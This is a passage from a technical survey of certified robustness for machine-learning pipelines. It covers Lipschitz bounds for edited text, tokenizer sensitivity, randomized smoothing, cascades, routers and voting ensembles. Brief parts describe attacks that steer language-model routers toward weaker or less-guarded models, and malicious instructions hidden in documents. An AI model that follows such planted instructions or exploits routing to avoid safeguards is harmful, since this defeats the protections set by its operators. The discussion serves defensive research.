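Koomullil's experiments tested certificates for individual stages but not their composition. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* describes a practical obstacle to testing composition. Researchers can recover the intermediate outputs of published pipelines from logs but cannot set them, so they cannot run a stage on an input of their choice.

*GenOS* (2026) proposes a similar certificate for systems that generate code. The certificate records which differences count at each interface, a bound for each stage, and whether each check that guards a commit is sound, has a known limit on false acceptances or has no support. It also limits the probability that at least one bound fails, which matters when some bounds come from sampling. If three bounds each fail with a probability of at most 0.1%, all three hold with a probability of at least 99.7%.

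### Lipschitz bounds for edited text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues built a text classifier with the kind of bound that Koomullil's encoder lacks. Their method, LipsLev, measures changes to the text in Levenshtein distance, or edit distance counted in characters. Inside the network, where the data are sequences of vectors, they use a related distance called ERP. For each way of aligning two sequences, ERP adds the distances between matched vectors to the lengths of the unmatched ones. The ERP distance is the smallest total over all alignments.

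Every stage then has a gain. For the layer that turns characters into vectors, the gain is the larger of the longest character vector's length, which covers insertions and deletions, and the greatest distance between two character vectors, which covers replacements. For a convolution, the gain is the sum of the norms of the filter's matrices, with one matrix for each position in the filter's window. The last stage compares the scores of two classes. The certified radius is the score margin divided by the product of the gains, rounded down because edits come in whole numbers. If the product is 1, a margin of 2.7 gives a certified radius of two edits.

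The trained networks had one convolutional layer, with every stage scaled to a gain of at most 1. In the table, "withstood attack" is the share of texts the network still classified correctly under a strong attack.

| Data | Accuracy | One edit: withstood attack | One edit: certified | Two edits: withstood attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
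| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

Each certificate took less than a fiftieth of a second to compute. On AG-News, trying every possible single edit showed that 62.1% of the texts were robust, so the certificates missed more than a third of them. The constraint also lowers accuracy. Similar networks with ordinary training reached 86% to 89% accuracy on SST-2, but their Lipschitz bounds, between 129 and 2,850, were too large to certify any text.

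LipsLev doesn't cover transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name the tokenizer as an obstacle, along with the unbounded sensitivity of attention. The tokenizer is a discrete first stage that groups characters into tokens, and its gain is the number of token edits that one character edit can cause.

*The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) analyses this gain for the most common type of tokenizer, which merges neighbouring pieces of text according to a ranked list of rules. The gain can be infinite. With one list of six rules, "aabb" repeated n times becomes n "aabb" tokens, but adding one b at the front changes every token to "baab" and leaves an extra b at the end.

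The gain is finite if every rule that creates a token ranks above every rule that uses it. Nidhögg proves that with m such rules, one character edit causes at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 token edits, and that the worst sets of rules allow at least about m²/10. GPT-2's 50,000 rules satisfy the condition, so the general limit for them is about 1.25 billion token edits. The true figure for GPT-2 is probably far lower, partly because its tokenizer first splits the text into short chunks, a step Nidhögg's analysis leaves out.

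The tokenizer's output goes to the embedding layer and then to attention. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) bounds how far k changed tokens can move the output of a model with one attention block, assuming bounded embeddings. The bound grows with √k and roughly in proportion to the length of the text. For 1,000 tokens, 12 attention heads, 768 dimensions and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound for one changed token is about 4,900. The bound also counts changes position by position, so inserting a token near the start can count as changing almost every token after it.

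### Certificates from random deletion

Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz bound for the network. *RS-Del* (2023) adapts it to text by deleting tokens at random from each copy before the vote. Let p be the probability of deleting each token and μ the winning class's share of the vote. If an attacker replaces r tokens, then with probability p^r the deletions remove all of them, and what remains is the same as for the original text. The winning share can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r, and the class keeps its majority as long as

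μ − 1 + p^r > 1/2.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this certifies five edits, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 is above the required 0.55 and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 is below it. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies the method to text classification and shows that replacements are the worst case, so the certificate also covers insertions, deletions and any mixture of the three. In practice μ is estimated from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

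The radius is larger if the attacker can use only one kind of edit, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. If the attacker can only insert tokens, the original class keeps a share of at least μ · p^r, which certifies six insertions in this example. For deletions alone, the share is at least 1 − (1 − μ) / p^r, which certifies 21 deletions. Most malicious instructions that an attacker might hide in a document are much longer than six tokens.

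*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate for longer texts, which can usually lose more tokens and remain recognisable. With RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, it increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods while losing at most two percentage points of accuracy. Each certificate required 4,000 randomly shortened copies of the text.

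These radii count tokens, so the r / L rule applies again if the attacker edits characters. If one character edit can cause up to three token edits, a radius of five tokens guarantees robustness to only one character edit.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic stand-in for meaning. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with a single edit, while a faithful paraphrase may need twenty. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to track meaning more closely by filtering the text variants before the vote and computing the radius on the filtered input. A guarantee for the original text would also require a bound on how much an edit can change the filter's output.

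## Routing, cascades and voting between certified models

In a chain, each model processes the previous model's output. Many systems instead have several models that can all answer the same input, and use a rule to choose which answer to return. Such a system can issue false certificates even if every model's own certificates are true, because a small change to the input can change which model's answer is returned.

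### How a cascade breaks sound certificates

A cascade tries its models in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. If no model can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last model's answer without a certificate. Treating the chosen model's certificate as a certificate for the whole cascade is unsound. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved this with a two-model counterexample in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*.

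We can reproduce it with single numbers as inputs and certificates of radius 1. Model A outputs "dog" for negative numbers and "cat" for all others. Model B outputs "cat" for every number.

- At x = −0.5, A outputs "dog" but cannot certify it, because its boundary at 0 is only 0.5 away. The cascade moves on to B and returns "cat" with B's certificate.
- At x′ = −1.2, A's boundary is 1.2 away, so A certifies "dog". The cascade stops there and returns "dog".

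The two inputs are 0.7 apart, so the cascade's certificate at x wrongly guarantees "cat" at x′. Both models' own certificates are true, since B outputs "cat" everywhere within 1 of x and A outputs "dog" everywhere within 1 of x′. The cascade's certificate fails because the cascade switches from B to A at x′.

If model A certifies "dog" at a nearby input x′, that certificate also covers x, so A must output "dog" at x too. Disagreement between the models at x is therefore a warning sign. If all the models give the same label at x and the last one certifies it, the cascade's answer is safe. Any model that certifies a nearby input must give that same label, because its certificate covers x. If no model certifies the nearby input, the cascade falls back on the last model, whose label cannot have changed because it was certified at x.

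Mangal and colleagues tested 15 cascades that Wong and co-workers had published for MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with two to seven models. They searched for perturbations within the certified radius that changed a cascade's answer. The table shows six of the cascades. "Overturned" is the share of correct, supposedly certified answers for which they found such a perturbation.

| Data and radius | Best single model: certified | Cascade: "certified" | Overturned | Cascade: correct under attack |
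|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| MNIST, l2 1.58 | 43.3% | 74.7% | 40.9% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 17.7% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

In the first row, the cascade appeared slightly better than the best single model, but its accuracy under attack was 11.2%, while the single model's 95.5% is guaranteed. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the best single model's certified accuracy, but their results support this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 cascades may be more robust than their best members, or a stronger attack may break them too, but their certificates are invalid in either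 case.

### Certifying the choice of model

The cascade's certificate lacks a proof that the choice of model stays the same throughout the certified region. If we can prove this up to a radius r₁, and the chosen model's answer has a certified radius r₂, the system's certified radius is the smaller of the two. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves this for a router that selects among models certified by randomized smoothing, and notes that the selected models can use deterministic certificates instead. If either certificate can fail with a small probability, the two probabilities add.

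The same premise applies to systems that fall back on a larger model when a small one has low confidence. Suppose the system keeps the small model's answer when its confidence is above 0.8. On one input, the confidence is 0.85 and has a Lipschitz bound of 2, so the system keeps using the small model for perturbations below 0.05 / 2 = 0.025. If the small model's label has a certified radius of 0.1, the system's certified radius is still 0.025, because a larger perturbation could switch the input to the large model. If the large model gives the same label with a certified radius of 0.06, the system's radius rises to 0.06, because both models return that label within that distance.

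Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, built a cascade with a sound certificate. Each model classifies noisy copies of the image, and the cascade accepts the most common label only if its share of the votes exceeds a threshold. The models with the most noise come first. Within the certified radius, the answering model must keep its label and no earlier model may start to answer with a different one. Suppose the threshold is half, and the first model abstains but gives a rival label 40% of its votes. If that model's noise has standard deviation 1, a perturbation of about 0.25 could raise the rival's share to half. The cascade's radius is then at most about 0.25, even if the second model's own radius is 0.64.

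A certified router can also combine a robust model with a more accurate one that has no certificates. Müller, Balunović and Vechev introduced this design in *Certify or Predict*, and Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended it to randomized smoothing. Their router uses the robust model when that model's uncertainty is below a threshold. They smooth the router as well, so its choice has a certified radius of its own. On ImageNet, the threshold had the following effect:

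| Threshold | Accuracy | Certified at l2 radius 1 | Choice of robust model certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate model only) | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 1.0 (robust model only) | 57.2% | 42.2% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.1, the system loses only 3.4 points of accuracy and certifies 28.2% of the images. But most of the remaining accuracy comes from images without a guarantee. Even at a radius of 0.25, the system certifies only 33.6%.

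Sun and colleagues' router chooses among noise levels because the best level increases with the radius being certified. On CIFAR-10 it certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for Jeong and Shin's cascade. A single classifier with a fixed, intermediate noise level certified 49.5% at that radius but none at radius 1.75, where the router certified 8.8%. The router is therefore useful mainly when one system has to cover a wide range of radii.

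Routers for language models, which send easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, usually have no such certificate. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found that altered queries could steer both open-source and commercial routers to the expensive model. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes attacks that steer queries to a weaker model or one with poorer safeguards. A robustness result for the well-guarded model is then of little use, because the attacker can avoid that model.

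*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends routing on trusted metadata, such as the task type that the calling program declares. If the route does not depend on the user's text, no edit to the text can change it, and only the chosen model's certificate matters.

### Voting

In a voting system, every model answers every input, so there is no route to certify. Mangal and colleagues give a sound rule for combining the certificates. In the worst case, a perturbation leaves all certified votes unchanged and moves every uncertified vote to the strongest rival. The winning label is therefore safe if

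certified votes for it > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

Suppose four of seven models certify "cat", one certifies "dog", and two output "cat" without a certificate. The condition holds, since 4 > 2 + 1. If one of the four loses its certificate, the condition fails, since 3 < 3 + 1, even though six models still output "cat". The condition also fails in the two-model counterexample, because B's one certified vote does not exceed A's one uncertified vote. The condition also works with weighted votes.

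A voting committee can have a larger certified radius than its weakest member. If three models agree and have certified radii of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.3, the committee's radius is 0.2, because two stable votes are enough for a majority. In a serial pipeline, a single weak stage can limit the whole budget. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for majority votes and applies it to committees of language models that judge other models' output. In its experiments, such committees were more robust than single judges. Certifying a committee would still require proving that each judge in the majority is stable.

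Mangal and colleagues show with a thought experiment that voting can raise certified accuracy. Suppose three models each correctly certify 50 of 100 images, and the vote certifies an image only if at least two models do. The 150 certificates can then cover at most 75 images, which happens when exactly two models certify each one. If all three models certify the same 50 images, voting gains nothing. In general, voting can also reduce certified accuracy to almost zero when the models' certified images barely overlap.

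The experiments by Mangal and colleagues came close to both unfavourable cases. Wong and co-workers had trained each later model in a cascade only on images that the earlier ones could not certify, so the sets of images that the models certified hardly overlapped. With equal votes, one MNIST committee certified just 0.01% of the images, compared with 95.5% for its best member. Learned weights mostly restored the best member's score by giving that member nearly all the votes. When Mangal and colleagues trained the models independently, the models were too similar for voting to improve on the best one.

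*CEAR* (2026) reports better results for ensembles certified with randomized smoothing. With noise of 0.5, a single smoothed model certified 39% of inputs at radius 1.5, while the ensembles certified 50% to 58%. At radius 0.5 the difference was small, and some ensembles did worse than the single model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers tampering with the training data, combining the members' certificates to bound how many wrong labels an ensemble can withstand.

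### Models that feed a reasoning stage

A reasoning stage can combine several models' outputs using knowledge about how those outputs relate. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) studies systems in which neural networks, called sensors, each output the probability that some statement is true. The reasoning stage computes the probability of a final answer from these probabilities. The paper's end-to-end certificate guarantees that an input perturbation of at most C_I changes this final probability by at most C_E.

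One approach first bounds how far a perturbation can move each sensor's probability, for instance with randomized smoothing. It then bounds the final probability over all combinations of values within those ranges. A yes-or-no answer is certified if its probability stays on the same side of 0.5.

One type of reasoning stage is a Markov logic network. It assigns a weight to every combination of true and false statements, and reduces the weight of combinations that break a rule. The probability of an answer is the share of the total weight that belongs to combinations in which the answer is true. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so that the "cat" sensor outputs 0.8, while the "animal" sensor still outputs 0.1. The rule is that cats are animals, and breaking it divides a combination's weight by 10. The combinations with a cat then weigh 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.152,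 and those without weigh 0.2. The probability of a cat is 0.152 / 0.352, or about 0.43, so the attack fails. To succeed, the attacker has to raise the "animal" sensor's output as well, or raise the "cat" sensor's output further.

### Why the reasoning stage is hard to check

Twenty-five statements have about 34 million combinations, and each further statement doubles the number. Adding up the combinations' weights is #P-hard in general. The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a logical formula has, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any.

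Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as computing the probability itself. They add an adjustable factor to the weight of every combination in which the answer is true. A small change in this factor moves the final probability most when the true and false combinations have equal total weight. Repeated queries to a fast robustness checker would locate that point. The factor at that point gives the original ratio of the two weights, and therefore the original probability, so a fast checker would also solve the counting problem.

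Useful bounds are still possible for particular systems. For Markov logic networks small enough to compute exactly, Yang and colleagues bound the weight of the true combinations and the total weight separately. Separate bounds alone would be loose, because the sensors could take different values in the two calculations. They therefore add the same adjustable terms to the logarithms of both weights. These terms cancel when the sensor values agree, and searching over the terms tightens the bound.

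They also state exact bounds for Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees, but their method for evaluating these bounds can return a saddle point instead of a maximum. An example is a statement that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, where each input's probability can range from 0.2 to 0.8. The method gives a maximum of 0.5, reached when both probabilities are 0.5, but probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.68. Checking all four corners of the range fixes this error.

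### Reported gains

Yang and colleagues' main image test used 25 sensors for 18 kinds of primate and seven larger groups, along with rules such as "a gorilla is a great ape" and "no monkey is a lemur". The results below are for smoothing noise of 0.25.

| l2 perturbation | Sensors attacked | Certified with rules | Certified without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
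| 0.50 | 10% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

The rules help most when few sensors are under attack, because the other sensors can correct the attacked ones. But all the sensors classify the same image, so an attacker who alters it can affect all of them at once. These figures therefore do not give the pipeline's certified accuracy against an altered image. The figures in the column without rules barely change with the number of sensors attacked, which suggests that they cover only the attacked sensors. That would make the gain from the rules look larger.

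A second test extracted stock prices from news articles and checked them against the reported price changes. This time the perturbation affected every sensor. When it could lower each sensor's top confidence by up to 0.5, the certified share was 100% with the rules and 94.7% without them. When the limit was 0.9, the certified share was 58.8% with the rules and 38.4% without them. These perturbations apply to the confidences, so the results don't guarantee robustness to edits in the articles.

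Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) cover the whole path from the image to the final probability in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. They compile the rules once into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, attach it to the neural networks, and propagate intervals through the combined graph. Compilation can be slow, and finding the circuit's exact extremes can still require checking 2ⁿ corners for n inputs. Intervals avoid this search but give looser bounds.

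In one test, the system added handwritten digits under l-infinity perturbations of 0.001. The verified share fell from 90.6% for two digits to 76.7% for five. Interval propagation through the circuit caused little of this drop, because an exact solver for the circuit reached only 78.3%. The drop is roughly what one would expect if each digit had a 95% chance of being verified and the sum required all of them, since 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

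A driving test used one network to detect red lights and cars ahead, and another to choose between braking and accelerating. The rules required braking for either hazard. The verified share fell from 96.8% for perturbations of 0.00001 to 82.6% for 0.0001 and zero for 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest perturbation is only about a quarter of one brightness step. The certificate also guarantees only that the two networks' outputs are consistent with the rules, and they are still consistent if the first network misses a red light and the second accelerates.

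## Certifying a whole pipeline by adding noise to its input

Stage-by-stage certificates need a gain or an input margin for every part of a pipeline, and one stage without either can block the whole proof. Randomized smoothing needs neither because it treats the entire pipeline as a black box. It runs the pipeline thousands of times, adding fresh Gaussian noise to the input each time, and returns the most common output. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to a single run of the original pipeline.

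Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each input number, and let p_A and p_B be the vote shares of the two most common outputs. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning output stays the same under every perturbation with an l2 length below

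certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula doesn't include the number of stages or their gains. Ten stages, each with a gain of 10, have a product bound of ten billion, but if 90% of the noisy runs agree, the radius is 0.64. If the pipeline is that sensitive, the noisy runs may well give many different outputs, and then the radius is small or zero.

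### Why the radius holds for any pipeline

The pipeline outputs A on a fixed set of inputs. Perturbing the original input by δ shifts the Gaussian distribution of its noisy copies by δ but leaves this set unchanged, so we need to know how much probability the set can lose when the distribution moves that far.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the answer. The loss is greatest when the set is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. In that case the share falls from p_A to

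Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower A's share from 0.9 to about 0.75, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 0.5 and raise the rival's share to 0.5. No other set loses more, so the limit applies to every pipeline, including those with thresholds or retrievers that have no finite Lipschitz constant. The limit also holds for pipelines that use random numbers, such as a language model that samples its tokens. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

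The result is also a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues note that later work showed that Φ⁻¹ of an output's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ with respect to the input, which is 2 for σ = 0.5. The gap between the two transformed shares, 1.28 and −1.28, is 2.56 and can shrink by at most 4 per unit of input change, so the certified radius is again 2.56 / 4 = 0.64. This is the margin certificate with a factor of 2 in place of √2, as in the l-infinity version.

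Certifying a pipeline this way requires all information about the input to pass through the noise, so no stage may read the clean input. The runs must also be independent, which means resetting any memory or conversation history between them.

Smoothing the whole pipeline can also avoid a difficult proof. In the sensing-reasoning systems of Yang and colleagues, certifying the sensors separately still requires bounding the reasoning stage, which is #P-hard in general. Smoothing only requires running that stage once for each noisy copy of the input, although even one exact run can be slow.

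### What the votes cost

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so they have to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh runs to compute a lower limit on its share. They allowed a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius was too large. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

The number of runs also caps the radius, because even a unanimous vote does not prove that the true share is 100%. With σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% chance of error, the caps are:

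| Runs, all with the same output | Share they prove | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Predicting without a certificate takes far fewer runs. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues' system answered in 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker may be able to make the system abstain, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie. The certificate protects against a wrong answer but does not guarantee that the system will answer.

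Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 need only one run and have no sampling error, an advantage that Brau and colleagues stress. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the usual number of samples impractical for large models and works out how using fewer changes the radius and accuracy.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification and much higher certified accuracy, such as 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But it replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation, while the black-box proof requires the network's own vote shares. Its certificates are therefore only as reliable as the approximation, and the two percentages are not directly comparable.

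The pipeline must also have few enough possible outputs to vote on. If a language model words its answer differently on every run, no answer gets a majority. One solution is to add a final stage that sorts answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless. The certificate then covers the class but not the wording.

### Discarded runs

Many pipelines reject some of their own outputs, for example when confidence is low or a format check fails. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that voting only among the remaining runs can give a false certificate.

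In their counterexample, the input is a single number and σ is 1. The pipeline discards noisy copies between −1 and 1, and outputs "left" for copies below −1 and "right" for copies above 1. At an input of −0.1, "left" gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. Putting the shares of the remaining votes into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but by symmetry the winner changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

The error arises because the proof covers the probability of a fixed set, but the proportion of runs that survive also changes as the input moves. Counting discarded runs in the total corrects this. "Left" then has 18.4% of all runs and "right" has 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.1. The correction doesn't change the pipeline's answers or require extra runs. Khilji and colleagues also prove that using shares of the surviving runs alone is safe when the retained inputs form a convex set. They found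 actual label changes inside the incorrect radii of a released confidence filter.

### A denoiser in front of a classifier

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64. An ordinary classifier fails on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

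Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. The denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise, not the attacker's perturbation. It needs no Lipschitz bound, because the vote is taken on the output of the denoiser and classifier combined. They trained the denoiser so that the classifier would give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. For image classification services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose internals they could not see, they trained it using other classifiers instead.

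In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, so they didn't have to train anything. A diffusion model is a type of image generator that learns to recover images from noisy copies, and it normally generates an image in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues instead chose the step whose noise level matches σ and used the model to estimate the clean image in a single step. This is faster, and the classifier is more accurate on the resulting images, probably because each further step adds new noise and destroys information about the original.

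The table gives certified robust accuracy on ImageNet at four l2 radii.

| Pipeline | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, ordinary classifier alone | 4% | 0% | – | – |
| Salman and colleagues, denoiser and same classifier | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Best result before Carlini and colleagues | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
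| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), which analyses how the denoiser's mistakes affect the classifier. If the true noise is σε and the denoiser estimates it as σε̃, the classifier receives the clean image plus σ(ε − ε̃). More noise therefore gives it images that look less like its training data. The certificate remains valid, but the classifier's votes agree less. To address this, the paper adjusts the noise so that the denoised image confuses the classifier as much as possible, then trains the classifier on the result. Training instead on images denoised after adding ordinary random noise gave 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3. Only 100 images were tested, so each of the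 paper's percentages has a standard error of about four or five points.

Even with that uncertainty, smoothing certifies far more images here than Lipschitz-constrained networks do. At radius 1, Carlini and colleagues' two models, with fewer than a billion weights in total, certified 54.3% of images, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. But they needed 10,000 runs per image instead of LipNeXt's one.

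*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) argues that the classifier limits such two-model pipelines, and uses the diffusion model itself to classify the noisy image.

### Outputs that are not labels

When a pipeline outputs an image, a set of objects or a list of numbers, two noisy runs almost never give identical results, so a majority vote is of little use. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the vote with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, given some distance between outputs.

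To certify input perturbations up to size s, we find the radius R of a ball around this centre that contains a share Φ(s/σ) of the outputs, which is about 69% for s = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. By the same argument as before, the ball still contains at least half of the outputs after any such perturbation. The ball around the new centre also contains half of them and is no larger, so the two balls must touch or overlap, and their centres are at most 2R apart. The full proof uses a slightly larger share to guarantee an overlap. Finding the smallest ball can be NP-complete, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others as the centre, which raises the limit to 3R.

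This limits how far the input to a later stage can move. If R = 0.1, the smoothed output moves by at most 0.3, so the next stage's decision is safe if its input margin is above 0.3. But the limit is not a gain, because it does not shrink to zero with the perturbation. Even for a tiny s, R is about the median distance between the outputs and the centre.

Averaging the outputs does give a Lipschitz bound if the outputs are bounded. When every output has length at most 1, the average has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 1.6 for σ = 0.5. An average over finitely many runs also has a sampling error, which counts as that stage's own error in the composition formula.

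### Noise inside the pipeline

The noise can also enter later in the pipeline. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea in its PixelDP method and introduced smoothing as a provable defence. PixelDP applies differential privacy to the pixels of an image instead of people's records, so a small change in the pixels can only slightly change the distribution of outputs. Any computation on a private output is also private, so the guarantee extends to every stage after the noise.

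If noise is added after an encoder, the certified radius around the image also depends on the encoder's gain. With a gain of 4, a radius of 0.64 around the encoder's output becomes 0.16 around the image. In return, the encoder runs once per image, and only the later stages run thousands of times. A skip connection that carries clean data past the noise would invalidate the guarantee.

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, use privacy theory to certify pipelines that look at the input several times. Each step adds its own noise and can use the results of earlier steps to decide what to do. If the steps have noise levels σ₁, σ₂, …, the radius formula applies to the whole pipeline with a single σ given by

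1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two steps with noise of 0.71 each, or 100 steps with noise of 5 each, are equivalent to one step with noise of 0.5. If the noise per step is fixed, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of steps, whereas a bound that multiplies the steps' gains can shrink it exponentially with the number of steps.

This rule can handle the bypass problem in retrieval pipelines. If the retriever and the language model both read the question's embedding, each can receive a separately noised copy, and the language model can also read the retrieved documents. The certificate covers changes to the embedding, but covering edits to the question itself would still require a gain for the encoder.

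Lyu and colleagues applied the rule to l-infinity attacks, for which Gaussian smoothing is weak. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the radius of 0.64 is divided by √150,528 ≈ 388 to convert it to l-infinity, leaving less than half a brightness step. Their first step uses a noisy image to choose a mask that hides irrelevant pixels, and the second classifies the masked image. If the mask hides three quarters of the pixels, the l2 change an l-infinity attacker can cause is halved, so the second step needs only half the noise. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 points, and ordinary accuracy by up to 15 points on a variant of CIFAR-10 that they designed to test adaptation.

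Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, extended the rule to a diffusion model that uses the original image repeatedly over 20 steps. Each step can choose its noise level from earlier results, as long as the sum of the 1/σᵢ² terms stays within a limit fixed in advance. They measured the share of 250 ImageNet images that the system classified correctly without abstaining. For σ = 1, their method reached 60.4%, compared with 62.0% for Carlini and colleagues' method. For σ = 1.5, it reached 46.8%, compared with 38.4% for Carlini and colleagues' method. DensePure, an earlier method that also denoises in several steps, reached 45.6%, which is three images fewer than the new method.

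The gain at higher noise needs checking because the printed algorithm starts with a budget of 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². The two are equal only when σ = 1. At σ = 1.5, code that follows the printed algorithm could use 1.5 times the budget the certificate allows.

### Adding up the chances of error

The failure probabilities of sampled certificates add up, as in the routing systems, and their sum is an upper bound on the chance that any of them fails, even if the errors are related. Kumar and Goldstein allow a 0.5% chance of error in finding the centre and another 0.5% in measuring R, so their final guarantee holds with at least 99% probability. A service that certifies 10,000 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of error, should expect up to ten false radii.

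The sum of the failure probabilities can become useless when one output needs many certificates. An image segmentation model labels every pixel, and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 of them. If each certificate is allowed a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the sum is about 50, which guarantees nothing about the whole image. Keeping the total at 0.1% requires a limit of about two in a hundred million per pixel. For a pixel with 100,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.5, this lowers the largest radius only from 1.91 to 1.79, but pixels with closer votes may lose their certificates. Smoothing the whole pipeline avoids most of this problem because only the final output needs a certificate.

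### Language models and retrieval

Gaussian noise works for pixels and embeddings, but it can't be added directly to words because they are discrete. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason to reformulate smoothing for text. The smoothing proof only requires a limit on how much the probability that the noisy input falls in any fixed set can change when the original input changes. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee in this general form, for any kind of noise. Huang and colleagues, for example, use random token deletion.

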